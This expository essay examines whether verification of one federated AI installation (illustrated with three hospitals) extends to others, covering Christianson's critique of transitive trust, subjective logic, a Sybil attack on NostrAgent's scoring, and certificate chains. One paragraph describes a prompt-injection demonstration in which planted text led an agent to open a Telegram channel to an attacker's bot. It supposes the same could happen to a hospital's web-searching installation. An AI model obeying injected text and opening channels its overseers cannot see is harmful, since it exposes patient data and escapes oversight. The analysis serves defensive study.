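# Transitive trust in federated AI systems: when verifying one installation says something about another

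## Installations, federations and what a verification establishes

Hospitals, banks and insurers increasingly run their own AI systems. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that continues a text using patterns learned from its training data. With suitable software around it, the model can answer questions and operate other programs. An *installation* is one running deployment of such a system under one operator. A *federation* is a group of installations under separate operators that exchange requests and data by agreed rules, with no operator in control of the others. Each installation in a federation is a *peer* of the rest.

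Trust here means acting as if a party or a claim were sound while bearing the risk that it is not. An operator in a federation can examine a peer before dealing with it, but it can rarely examine all of them, so it would like to rely on examinations that others have made. If A has verified B, and B has verified C, what can A conclude about C? A relation is *transitive* if it must hold from A to C whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C. "Taller than" is transitive, but "friend of" is not, and neither is trust.

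Much of this still lies in the future. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, draws on conversations with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. It reports that few organisations deliberately connect AI agents, even internally. Field records of federations are therefore scarce.

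### Three hospitals, one model

Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, each run the same open-weight assistant. Its developer has published the *weights*, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns input into output, so anyone can download them. A has verified B, and B has verified C, but A has never examined C. C's installation asks A's installation for the medication list of a patient who has moved between the two hospitals. A is now the *relying party*, the one that must decide whether to act on a claim about a peer.

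The hospitals are invented, but the arrangement has real counterparts. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own premises and keep patient data there, whereas proprietary models typically run in a developer's cloud. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* describes this advantage. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek-Based Applications in Healthcare* lists the choices of 20 top-ranked Chinese hospitals. Three of them could truthfully say that they run DeepSeek-R1, but their installations differ. The PLA General Hospital runs R1 on Ascend hardware with a local knowledge base. Peking Union Medical College Hospital combines it with other open-source models in a service that spans care and management, and Peking University First Hospital pairs it with a second model, Qwen-Plus, for research work.

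An installation has more parts than its model. The *system prompt* is a standing text that the operator puts in front of every conversation. *Tools* are other programs that the model can call, such as a search of patient records. The *surrounding software*, which the literature calls a harness or scaffold, carries out the steps that the model proposes and returns the results to it as new input. *Memory* is whatever that software keeps from earlier sessions, and the *inputs* are what users, documents and peers send in. Two installations of one model can differ in all of these:

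| Part | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The published file | The same file | The same file |
| System prompt | Draft letters; give no advice on drugs | Ask about allergies and current medicines before advising on a drug | Answer at once |
| Tools | Read access to records | Read access and a drug-interaction database | Read and write access, web search |
| Surrounding software | Holds each outgoing message until a doctor approves it | Logs every step for a pharmacist to sample | Sends messages without review |
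| Memory | None between sessions | A separate store for each patient | One store for a whole ward |
| Inputs | Staff; requests from B | Staff; requests from A and C | Staff and patients; requests from B |

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the point as a formula, behaviour = f(weights, scaffolding, context), where scaffolding covers the prompt, memory and tools, and context covers the users, the task and the human oversight. Someone who examines only the weights cannot work out the behaviour unless the other two terms stay fixed or make no difference. In their thought experiment, which is similar to the table above, two clinical systems share a model, and a doctor asks both about a drug interaction. One answers the question as asked. The other has software that makes it collect the patient's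 history, medicines and allergies before it commits to an answer.

How much difference the other parts make in practice seems to depend on the model. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models under four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers. Coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which scaffold had been used for each. The prompt to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for such help from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four scaffolds. The study was small, with 60 transcripts per model.

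Results for coding agents are similarly mixed. In *DCAS* (2026), one fine-tuned model (given further training for a particular kind of work) scored 49.7% in OpenHands, the scaffold from which most open training data of this kind comes, but only 20.4% in another scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The base models, without the further training, varied less. By contrast, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) covers eight configurations from six scaffold families, with identical weights and tasks, and finds that the model's abilities carry over well. This is a developer's account of its own model, and coding success is quite different from what a hospital would worry about, but the finding is evidence against the claim that changing the scaffold always ruins a result.

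Stored memories can change an agent's behavior even if nobody touches the weights, the prompt or the code. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same models with no stored memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones, over five trials per scenario. Biased memories consistently degraded the models' tool calls, while neutral memories barely did. An examiner would therefore want to see Hospital C's shared ward store as part of the installation. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) likewise holds that, for anyone evaluating a complete agent, replacing the memory module creates a different system.

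### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Schemes for extending assurance from one installation to another rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the *hash*, a short string, often 64 characters, that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that matches it. If the three hospitals each hash their weights and get the same string, they hold identical copies, but the match doesn't show whether the model is any good.

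A *digital signature* is a mark on a file that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If B signs a test report, A can establish that the holder of B's key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tests took place. Li and Xia (2026) stress in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* that a valid signature proves neither that an event happened nor that the record of it is complete.

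After checking a signature, A still needs to know whose key produced it. An *identity certificate* is an authority's signed statement that a key belongs to a named party. To rely on it, A must already accept the authority's own key without further proof, which makes the authority a *trust anchor* for A. Authorities can also certify other authorities, forming chains of certificates.

### Four questions inside the word "verified"

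When hospital A records that it has verified hospital B, the entry could answer any of four questions, and people often run them together.

A certificate lets A confirm that a request comes from hospital B and not from an impostor. Reid and colleagues place this under identity management, which gives each agent a stable identity and links it to its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Confirming B's identity does not establish that anyone has tested the system B runs.

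To check what another installation is running, A needs *configuration attestation*, which is signed evidence of the software and weights in use. A compares this evidence with *reference values*, the hashes it has approved. It is easy to overestimate what the evidence covers, because the hashes of the weights and the system prompt can both match even when the contents of memory have changed.

Neither answer settles the question *how does it behave?* For that, somebody has to test the installation or study its record in operation. A signed account of the results is a *behavioural attestation*, and what it establishes depends on the cases tried. B's assistant might do well on 500 questions about adult prescriptions and badly on children's doses, which nobody thought to include. Reid and colleagues also point out that one example is enough to show that a system has some capability, but no finite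 set of tests rules out a capability that the other side has reason to conceal.

The last question, *what may it do?*, is more about what people have decided than about a property of the system. In Li and Xia's terms, evidence of a party's identity does not settle its authority unless a delegation ties the party to the particular action and its scope. Suppose A is certain that the request for the medication list comes from C, that C runs the approved weights and that C's assistant scores well on every test. A may still find that nobody has given C's installation permission to read this patient's record.

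A single chain can mix these up. A may have checked B's certificate in an afternoon, while B spent a week putting clinical questions to C's assistant, and both hospitals would record the result as "verified". An answer can also go out of date, because an operator can rewrite a system prompt the next day. Even a good answer doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Li and Xia reasonably treat whether evidence is sufficient for a stated decision as a separate judgement from whether it is authentic. Evidence that would justify telling C how many beds are free might not justify sending it a list of a patient's medicines.

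### Three tiers of governance, and the control lost at each

Who governs the installation largely determines who can obtain these answers. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. They define an agent as a system in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, not on their technical capability.

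Under *singular governance*, one organisation deploys every agent. Hospital A might have one agent that sorts referrals and another that books appointments. Its engineers can read both agents' logs, change their system prompts, stop them, roll back their work, and test them together before they affect any patient. The hospital can answer all four questions itself, and its trust is based on provenance, because it deployed the agents. The pair may still be unsafe, since agents that pass their own tests can fail in combination, but the hospital has every available control.

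Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under a common framework. The framework combines an agreement on obligations, agent configuration, liability and disputes with infrastructure such as message formats and a shared identity system. The participants may draw up the rules together, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets the framework for both. The three hospitals belong in this tier once they sign an agreement on how their installations exchange data. Two departments of one hospital would also belong in it if each governed its own agents.

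An operator that enters this tier can no longer inspect the whole system. A cannot examine the design, configuration or running state of C's installation. C keeps its own logs, and without shared identities and a shared log, nobody can combine the two hospitals' records to reconstruct an accident.

The operator also can no longer undo actions alone. Once A has sent the medication list, A cannot take it back. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 in the middle of a negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

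Testing is also harder, because A does not control C's installation and so cannot put it in a test environment. A can test against stand-ins for C, but the results are only as good as A's guesses about how C's installation is set up. A framework can restore some of this control by requiring joint tests, incident reports and signed logs. How much it restores depends on what the members agree to and whether they comply.

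In *open environments*, agents deal with unknown counterparts over public infrastructure, with no shared framework. Without the agreement, the operator has nobody with the authority to vouch for a newcomer, issue and withdraw identities, compel disclosure or order a shutdown. An agent that cheats can return under another name. Reputation is a weak substitute, because one party can register many identities and have them praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. The operator still controls its own agents, including their tools and spending limits. Reid and colleagues advise it to treat any counterpart as potentially hostile. It can restrict what its agents can do, or join voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Reid and colleagues call the latter arrangement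 *polycentric governance* and consider its infrastructure largely immature.

An operator can also end up in the open tier without choosing to. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security research group, which used *prompt injection* (instructions planted in text that an agent reads) to make an agent set up a new chat channel. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. Hospital C's installation has web search. If a page it retrieves contains such instructions and the model follows them, the installation will be connected to a party not bound by any agreement among the hospitals, and neither A nor B would find the connection in its own logs.

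## Why trust does not pass along a chain

Security researchers were already asking hospital A's question about C in the 1990s. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, objected to accounts of trust that let B add to A's trust assumptions without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. Christianson (2013) set out the argument at length in *Living in an Impossible World*.

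Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage, and he recommends Carol's, where his car gets excellent service. Carol serves Bob so well because she fancies him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Bob is honest, and he is right to trust Carol with his own car, but his experience is evidence of how she treats him, not of how she would treat Alice.

The same problem can arise in hospitals. C's installation keeps one memory store for a whole ward. If B has been sending it requests for months, that store may hold details of how B words its questions and which units B uses for doses. B's tests then go well, and B truthfully reports this. But when A sends its first request, C's installation has nothing stored about A, so B's results may not carry over.

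### Equality, implication and reliance

Some relations do pass along a chain of any length. If A's weights file has the same hash as B's, and B's has the same hash as C's, then A's has the same hash as C's. Logical implication works this way too. If C's software sends every request about opioids to a doctor, and logs everything it sends to a doctor, then it logs every request about opioids. Neither conclusion depends on what anyone thinks of anyone else.

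On most accounts, knowledge also passes along a chain. Christianson points out that if Alice knows that Bob knows something, then Alice knows it too, because nobody can know what is false. People rely on trust when they lack that certainty, so in his view trust always involves risk. In an example he borrows from Helen Nissenbaum, Alice may feel safe in a room with a psychopath because he is shackled to the wall, but that doesn't mean she trusts him.

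Even a transitive relation helps A only if A can establish the links. A can hash its own file. Whether B's file matches C's is a matter of fact, but if A has only B's report that their hashes match, A's belief depends on trusting B.

Reliance is another relation that passes along a chain, and it is easy to mistake for trust. The philosopher Mark Alfano gives an example in a post, *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*. A passenger relies on the pilot, and the pilot relies on the ground crew to maintain the plane, so the passenger relies on the ground crew, whether she knows it or not. Similarly, once Hospital A acts on C's answers, it relies on any contractor who maintains C's server.

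Relying on someone does not require trusting them if there is a way to check their work. In one of Christianson's examples, Alice wants a security certificate for her software. Bob has the authority to issue it, and he relies on Carol to run the tests. Alice therefore relies on Carol too, whom she may never have heard of. But the tests are public, so Alice can run them herself, or ask someone she trusts to run them, and find out whether Bob acted correctly.

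If trust passed along chains as reliance does, an installation could not limit its risks or even list them. Bob could decide to trust Rob, whom Alice believes to be an attacker, and Alice would then be trusting Rob as well. If Bob kept his arrangements private, she might find out only when it was too late. Christianson calls this *promiscuous transitivity* and finds it in hierarchies of certificate authorities, among other places. In a federation, a hospital with 12 direct peers, each with 12 further peers and so on, would be trusting up to 144 installations at the second step and 1,728 at the third, because of decisions it took no part in. It might not be able to get a list of them by asking, since operators often have commercial or privacy reasons not to disclose whom they trust.

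### The attempted proof and Carol's message

If A trusts B and B trusts C, it does not follow that A trusts C. Christianson shows why by trying to prove that it does. He models trust as a rule of inference, in which Alice trusts Bob about X if she believes X whenever she believes that Bob says X. This trust is specific to X. Christianson quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who trusts one person to return a loan of $10 but not $10,000, and another to return $10,000 but not to babysit.

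Christianson then splits this trust into two parts. Alice trusts Bob's *competence* about X if, whenever she believes that Bob believes X, she believes X. She trusts his *honesty* about X if, whenever she believes that he says X, she believes that he believes it. Together these give back the original rule. To make the proof as easy as possible, Christianson grants that Alice trusts Bob in both respects. She also believes that Bob trusts Carol about X, and that Carol says X. Her reasoning then goes like this:

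1. If Bob were aware of what Alice is aware of, he would believe that Carol says X.
2. Bob trusts Carol about X, so he would then believe X.
3. Alice trusts Bob's competence about X, so she believes X herself.

The proof would work equally well if Bob were a liar, so at least one step must be faulty. The fault is in step 1. Alice knows what Carol said to her, but she cannot deduce from this what Bob believes Carol says to him.

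In Christianson's counterexample to transitive trust, Carol holds the backup key for Bob's presence in the cloud. While Bob is offline, Carol faces a fatal power-down and must either broadcast the key or destroy it. If she broadcasts it, Bob will keep his access, but everyone else will have the key too. If she destroys it, nobody can get it, including Bob. Bob's security policy determines whether access or secrecy matters more. Bob trusts Carol to follow the policy, but Alice has never seen it. Carol then asks Alice to pass on a message to Bob, which gives his key as 281478a6f9032e49.

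If Alice reasons along the chain, she will believe that this string is Bob's key. Bob knows the message means that Carol has destroyed the key. Carol has misled Alice while doing exactly what Bob trusted her to do. Bob hasn't betrayed Alice either, because he has said nothing to anyone.

Installations could misunderstand one another without any deceit. Suppose B and C agreed last year to count an event as an incident only if it harmed a patient. C now reports to B that it had no incidents this quarter, and B understands the report correctly. If A sees the same report but doesn't know about the agreement, it may conclude that C's assistant made no serious errors, which could be wrong.

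Christianson suggests a narrower rule, on which Alice believes X only when she believes that Bob says X *to her*. She can also assume that whatever Bob announces publicly counts as said to her. So despite the counterexample, A can use B's findings about C if B publishes them in terms that every member has agreed on. A can then treat them as addressed to itself and weigh them as B's testimony. The garage problem remains, though, because B can be honest, public and precise about how C treats B and still tell A little about how C will treat A.

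Christianson also draws a more hopeful conclusion for people who design shared systems. Users don't have to agree on whom to trust, or reveal it, as long as each has its own reasons to believe that the system is safe. He considers this sort of design more like diplomacy than engineering. He imagines a bank that requires two employees with different keys to open its safe. The bank may distrust its managers, or it may want to protect their families, since a robber would have to kidnap two families instead of one. It never has to disclose its reason. Three hospitals could likewise adopt a rule that two people approve every outgoing record. A might want the rule because it doubts C's model, while C might want it because it worries about its own night staff.

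### Alfano's case for transitive trust

Alfano accepts that people often trust someone who trusts somebody they distrust, but he claims in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* that trust is not functioning as it should in such cases. Suppose a woman tells a friend her secrets and finds out that the friend passes them all on to a sister the woman distrusts. She will probably stop confiding in the friend. On this view, well-functioning trust is transitive, symmetric (each party trusts the other) and reflexive (each party trusts itself), so it sorts people into communities whose members all trust one another.

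In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, Alfano argues that B's trust in C gives A only a *pro tanto* reason to trust C, meaning one that carries some weight but that other reasons can override. He argues that people who are competent in a field are usually also good at judging others in it, as pianists are better than most people at judging pianists. He also argues that someone who bears A goodwill is unlikely to knowingly recommend a party that will betray A.

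B's recommendation gives A a reason to trust the recommended party, but *A note on the topology of trust* (2016) adds that if A refuses, A gains a reason to withdraw trust from B. Its example is the 2016 American presidential campaign. When Bernie Sanders endorsed Hillary Clinton, one of his delegates decided to trust her because Sanders did, while other supporters booed him.

These arguments seem weaker for hospitals than for pianists. A hospital can be good at running its own assistant and poor at auditing someone else's, because auditing takes test cases, staff time and access to a system under another operator's control. B might also wish A well but be careless, or have its own reasons to want C admitted. The garage example is also a problem for Alfano, since everyone's trust in it appears to function properly and Alice still loses out. Alfano counts good sense as a component of trust,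 alongside competence and goodwill, so he could reply that Bob showed poor sense in failing to notice why Carol was so helpful. But then a chain works well only if every member knows how its own experience is unrepresentative, which is a lot to ask.

Alfano ties literal transitivity to small communities in which everyone knows everyone, and his paper concentrates on groups of 3 to 15 people. Larger communities need what he calls *vicarious* trust. A trusts C vicariously through B if A trusts B in some field, B trusts C in that field, and A trusts B's judgement about who is trustworthy in it. Hospital A has no grounds for trusting B's judgement, because it has verified B's installation but has never looked at how B verifies other people's.

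### Buying transitivity with liability

B can give A a better reason to deal with C by accepting some of the risk. Alfano calls this vouching, and it makes B accountable if C proves untrustworthy. Clarke, Christianson and Xiao (2013), in *Trust*, turn the idea into a protocol. Suppose hospital C wants the medication list from A, which doesn't know C. B guarantees to A that C will use the list only for treatment, and promises to pay A an agreed sum, the *forfeit*, if C uses it for anything else. C pays B a *commission* for the guarantee and promises B a forfeit of its own. Payments pass only between A and B or between B and C. If C misuses the list, B owes A the forfeit whether or not C ever pays B.

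A has to trust B to pay if C misbehaves, but it no longer has to trust C or even know who C is. C could guarantee a fourth hospital in the same way, and since each promise binds only two neighbours, the chain can have any number of steps. The paper calls this relation "trust*" to distinguish it from ordinary trust, and Christianson describes it as transitive.

The terms of the guarantee depend on B's opinion of C. Suppose B promises to pay A €10,000 if C misuses the data, and puts the chance of misuse at 1%. If B expects to recover nothing from C, its expected loss is €100, so it will want a commission of more than that. If B puts the chance at 20%, the commission has to exceed €2,000, and C may decide to do without the data. Clarke and colleagues notice that if C's forfeit to B is larger than B's forfeit to A, B profits when C defaults and may hope that it does. If C pays a commission instead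 of a forfeit, B is like an insurer and hopes that nothing goes wrong.

The scheme has no arbiter whom everybody trusts. In one of the paper's applications, e-mail, a guarantor promises the recipient a small payment if a message turns out to be spam. A recipient could claim everything is spam and collect the payments, but the guarantor would then raise its price or stop offering guarantees. This is plausible, but the paper contains no evidence of how guarantors would behave, because Clarke and colleagues had only an initial implementation and had not yet run their planned simulations.

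The chain gives A a right to compensation, which suits some losses better than others. A payment can make up for wasted computing time, but it cannot make a patient's medication list private again, and the patient isn't a party to any of the guarantees. B might also be unable to pay, for example if it has guaranteed 30 installations that run the same model and one flaw makes them all default in the same week.

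### Trusting someone's work and trusting their recommendations

Where nobody offers a guarantee, A could still try to calculate how much of B's confidence in C to adopt. Much of the literature on this uses *subjective logic*, a method associated with the computer scientist Audun Jøsang. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) explains that subjective logic separates *functional trust*, an opinion about a party's ability to perform some function, from *referral trust*, an opinion about its ability to recommend others. A chain of trust is valid only if the last link is functional trust and all earlier links are referral trust.

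By that standard, the hospitals' chain is invalid at its first link. A tested B's assistant, so it has functional trust in B, but it needs referral trust in B to learn about C. Alice's chain in the garage example is valid, because she trusted Bob's recommendations and Bob trusted Carol's work, but she still got a poor deal. Subjective logic assumes that referral trust is transitive, which Christianson disputes.

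Referral trust needs separate evidence. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) proposes updating it based on a party's past referrals, so that a party that has given erroneous ones counts for less. This would help a hospital that has already dealt with several of the parties B recommended, but not a hospital considering B's first recommendation.

Subjective logic expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A fourth number, the base rate, records how probable the claim would be without any evidence. To use B's opinion about C, A *discounts* it by its own opinion of B as a recommender. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the rule:

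- A's belief about C = A's belief in B × B's belief about C
- A's disbelief about C = A's belief in B × B's disbelief about C
- A's uncertainty about C = A's disbelief in B + A's uncertainty about B + (A's belief in B × B's uncertainty about C)

Suppose A's opinion of B as a recommender is 0.8 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty, and B's opinion of C is 0.9 belief, no disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. A's belief about C is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, A's disbelief about C is 0, and A's uncertainty about C is 0.1 + 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28. A's disbelief in B turns into uncertainty about C, which seems right, because praise from an unreliable source is no evidence that C is bad.

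Longer chains weaken the evidence further. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies the same operator to neural networks, describes evidence from a partially reliable source as losing strength and gaining uncertainty. With five recommenders in a row, each with a belief of 0.8, A's belief about C falls to about 0.29, and nearly all the rest is uncertainty.

Discounting a recommendation accounts for doubts about the recommender, but it would not have protected Alice. Bob was honest and accurate about his own experience, so she could reasonably have given his recommendation a high weight.

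A harder problem arises when several reports reach A through the same party. Subjective logic has a second operation, *consensus*, which combines opinions from independent sources. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* points out that discounting does not distribute over consensus, so their order changes the result. Suppose B passes on two reports about C, each with a belief of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and A's opinion of B is the same as before. If A combines the reports and then discounts the result, the standard consensus formula gives a belief of about 0.76. If A discounts each report before combining them, the belief is about 0.84. This is higher than A's belief of 0.8 in B, even though both reports came through B, because the second calculation counts A's single opinion of B as two independent pieces of evidence.

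EigenTrust, a method for peer-to-peer networks, starts with what Karma3 Labs' *Local Trust* calls local trust values, which record how much each peer trusts the others it has dealt with directly. A may trust B more than B trusts A. The method scales each peer's values so that they add up to 1, weights them by that peer's own trust score, and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. A peer that trusts 20 others must therefore divide a fixed amount of trust among them. Members of a clique can still pass trust around among themselves, so EigenTrust also gives some weight to peers that its operators have chosen to trust in advance.

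### NostrAgent and the 20 invented intermediaries

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, apply a score of this general kind to AI agents. NostrAgent is a design that lets agents under different operators identify one another, delegate tasks and make payments without any central registry. Any agent can publish a signed attestation that another agent has some capability, with a weight w between 0 and 1 for its confidence. To decide about a stranger, an agent looks for paths of attestations that lead from peers its operator already trusts to the stranger, and combines them:

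trust(A, B) = 1 − ∏ₚ (1 − d^|p| × ∏ᵢ wᵢ)

Here p runs over the paths from A to B, |p| is the number of steps in a path, and the wᵢ are the weights along it. The factor d, 0.5 by default, halves a path's value with every step. By default, the search stops at four steps and drops any path with a value below 0.01. The combining rule, a *noisy-OR*, treats each path as an independent chance of being right, and the score is the chance that at least one of them is.

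With every weight at 0.9, the formula gives these scores:

| Attestations that lead from A to the target | Value of each path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attestation | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One two-step path | 0.5² × 0.9² ≈ 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One three-step path | 0.5³ × 0.9³ ≈ 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 7 three-step paths | ≈ 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 20 three-step paths | ≈ 0.09 | 0.85 |

A single misjudged peer can inflate the combined score, even though the single-path scores look suitably cautious. Suppose A attests such a peer, M, at 0.9. M creates 20 new identities and attests each of them, and all 20 attest a target that M has chosen. A now has 20 three-step paths to the target, and the score is about 0.85. Seven invented intermediaries would be enough to exceed the 0.45 that a direct attestation from A would give. M can also raise every attestation under its control from 0.9 to 1, which increases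 the score to about 0.91.

This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. Christianson compares it to ballot stuffing and warns that reputation systems are vulnerable to it wherever new identities are easy to create.

The formula is vulnerable because all 20 paths begin with the same step, A's attestation of M, and the noisy-OR counts that step 20 times. If A is wrong about M, every path fails. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that shared steps always bias the score upwards, and they show that the overestimate is at most 1/16 for any two two-step paths that share one step. This bound comes from the case where every weight is 1. Each path is then worth 0.25, and the formula gives 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. Counting the shared step only once gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.375, which is lower by 0.0625, or 1/16.

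The bound is correct but offers little reassurance, because it doesn't cover the paths that can overlap. If each peer can attest another only once for a given capability, two different two-step paths from A to the same target cannot share a step, so overlap begins with three-step paths. In the example with 20 intermediaries, the corrected calculation is 0.45 × (1 − (1 − 0.45²)²⁰), or about 0.445, while the formula gives 0.85. The overestimate is about 0.41, more than six times the stated bound. Larsen and Moghaddam leave measuring the size of the bias in realistic networks to future work.

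NostrAgent's main defence against fake identities is to tie each identity to a payment of at least 1,000 satoshis (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). In tests, the decay factor alone was not enough. It held the fakes' score to 0.714 when three peers linked them to the honest network, compared with 1.0 for an honest peer, but a ring of 20 fake identities still reached 0.998. With the payment requirement, that ring costs about 20,000 satoshis.

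Larsen and Moghaddam call the scheme Sybil-deterrent and do not claim that it is Sybil-resistant, because the cost grows only in proportion to the number of identities. An attacker also needs only enough trust to pass A's threshold, and five identities already reach 0.48 for 5,000 satoshis. If a bitcoin cost $100,000, five identities would cost $5 and the full ring $20. That might deter a spammer who needs thousands of rings, but it would not deter someone who wants a particular patient's records.

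A could raise the price, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Warnings from other peers wouldn't lower the score, because NostrAgent permits only positive attestations, to stop peers from attacking each other with bad ratings. A can withdraw its attestation of M, which removes all 20 paths at once, but only after discovering its mistake. Counting the shared step once from the start would be safer, because the target's score could then never exceed the 0.45 that A gives M, however many intermediaries M invents.

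## What an identity certificate proves about a distant peer

M could invent 20 intermediaries in NostrAgent because any agent may vouch for any other. Identity certificates restrict who can vouch, because a relying party accepts a stranger's key only if a chain of signed statements connects that key to one of its trust anchors. M can still make up identities, but they are useless unless a trust anchor, or an issuer the anchor has approved, signs for them. But a chain of certificates establishes something much narrower than whether A should trust C.

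### From C's key to an authority that A accepts

OpenID Federation is a recent standard for building such chains. Its first final version, *OpenID Federation 1.0* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. In May, *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) separated the general machinery from the parts specific to particular login protocols, without adding any functions. The general part works with any protocol, so hospitals could use it to identify their AI installations.

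Let hospital C belong to a regional health network, Region, which a national health authority, National, has admitted to the federation. Hospital A accepts National as its trust anchor. It obtained National's public key when it joined, by a secure route that the standard leaves to the members. Each member's name is a web address. When a request arrives in C's name, A proceeds as follows:

1. A fetches C's *entity configuration*, a file that C publishes about itself at a fixed address and signs with its own key. The file contains C's public key and gives Region as C's superior.
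2. A fetches Region's configuration, which gives National as Region's superior and the address at which Region publishes statements about its members.
3. From that address A fetches a *subordinate statement*, in which Region links C's name to C's public key.
4. A fetches National's configuration and National's statement about Region, which links Region's name to Region's key.
5. A checks the signatures from the top down. National's key, which A already has, verifies the statement about Region and so gives A Region's key. Region's key verifies the statement about C and gives A C's key, which in turn verifies C's own configuration. A also checks that every statement is still within its dates.

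All these files are public, so an impostor could send A the same chain. A therefore also needs C's installation to sign the request.

If everything verifies, A can conclude little more than that this key belongs to this name, according to Region, whose own key National has confirmed. The name is a web address, and A needs some other source to know that the address belongs to the hospital where the patient stayed. Region may have sent someone to the hospital to check, or it may have answered an e-mail, and its signature would look the same in both cases. C could also replace its model, and every statement in the chain would still verify, because none of them is evidence of what runs behind the key. In the standard by Hedberg and colleagues, the basis for trust is that two parties belong to the same federation, and confidence in a party's security or past performance is largely out of scope.

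Even this narrow conclusion depends on National's recommendation of Region. When National signs for Region, it confirms Region's key and also authorizes Region to sign for others. A must therefore have referral trust in National, meaning that A trusts National to judge who will identify hospitals carefully.

### Why a plain hierarchy makes A trust every issuer

Christianson uses a tree of seven parties to show how far this reliance spreads. One authority, here called Top, has two others below it, Left and Right, each with two clients. Edwina, a client of Left, wants the public key of George, a client of Right whom she has never met.

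Edwina trusts Left to give her George's correct key, but Left doesn't know it and relies on Top, which in turn relies on Right. Edwina therefore has to assume that Top's trust in Right is justified, although she deals with neither. If Right gave her its other client's key under George's name, she couldn't tell. If George looks up Edwina's key, the reliance runs the other way, from Right to Top and from Top to Left. For every client to be able to find every other client's key, all the authorities have to trust one another, and all the clients have to trust the entire tree. Christianson calls the hierarchical approach "hopelessly risky" and finds similar problems in systems where users sign for one another's keys without a central authority.

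Relying parties today usually hold the top authority's key themselves, so they only need to follow a chain downwards. This shortens the chain but doesn't reduce the number of issuers A has to trust, because in a plain hierarchy any issuer can sign for any name. If National has admitted 21 regional networks, C's name is only as safe as the least careful of the 22 issuers, including those that have never dealt with C.

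In 2011, browsers accepted certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, for any website. In July, an intruder used its systems to issue a certificate for Google's domain, although Google wasn't a customer, and somebody then used the certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. The chain was formally valid because the certificate was signed with DigiNotar's genuine key. The fraud came to light in late August, when a user reported a warning from Chrome. Google had given Chrome a built-in list of the few authorities that could sign for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

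Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it didn't warn the public. Its records were incomplete, and an issuer can't revoke a certificate it doesn't know exists. Browser makers therefore stopped accepting all DigiNotar certificates, including legitimate ones such as those of Dutch government websites. The company went bankrupt in September.

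### Limits on length, names and time

Both X.509, the certificate format that browsers use, and OpenID Federation let an authority limit what the issuers below it can do. For X.509, Cooper (2008), in *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile*, has separate fields for most of these limits. The two systems compare roughly as follows:

| What the limit controls | X.509 | OpenID Federation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of issuers in the chain | Path length, part of the basic constraints | Maximum path length |
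| Names an issuer can sign for | Name constraints | Naming constraints |
| Rules that members must meet | Policy constraints: certificates must carry an accepted policy | Metadata policy: declared settings must fit the rules |
| Duration | Expiry date on each certificate | Expiry date on each statement |
| Early withdrawal | Signed lists of revoked certificates | Issuer withdraws its statement; members can publish revoked keys |

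A limit on path length can reject a chain in which every signature is genuine. Suppose National's statement about Region sets the maximum path length to 1, which means that at most one issuer may stand between National and the member at the end of the chain. Region is short of staff, so it authorises a software supplier, Supplier, to enrol hospitals. Supplier enrols C. A now collects these statements:

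- C's configuration, signed by C
- a statement about C, signed by Supplier
- a statement about Supplier, signed by Region
- a statement about Region, signed by National

A finds that all the signatures verify and nothing has expired. But two issuers, Region and Supplier, stand between National and C, and National allows only one. Under the rules of Hedberg and colleagues, A must treat the whole chain as invalid, even though C is a real hospital and the key really is C's. Region could solve the problem by signing for C itself, or National could raise the limit to 2. The limit stops Region from passing on its power to admit members without National's agreement, but it doesn't restrict how many hospitals Region admits itself or how carefully Region checks them.

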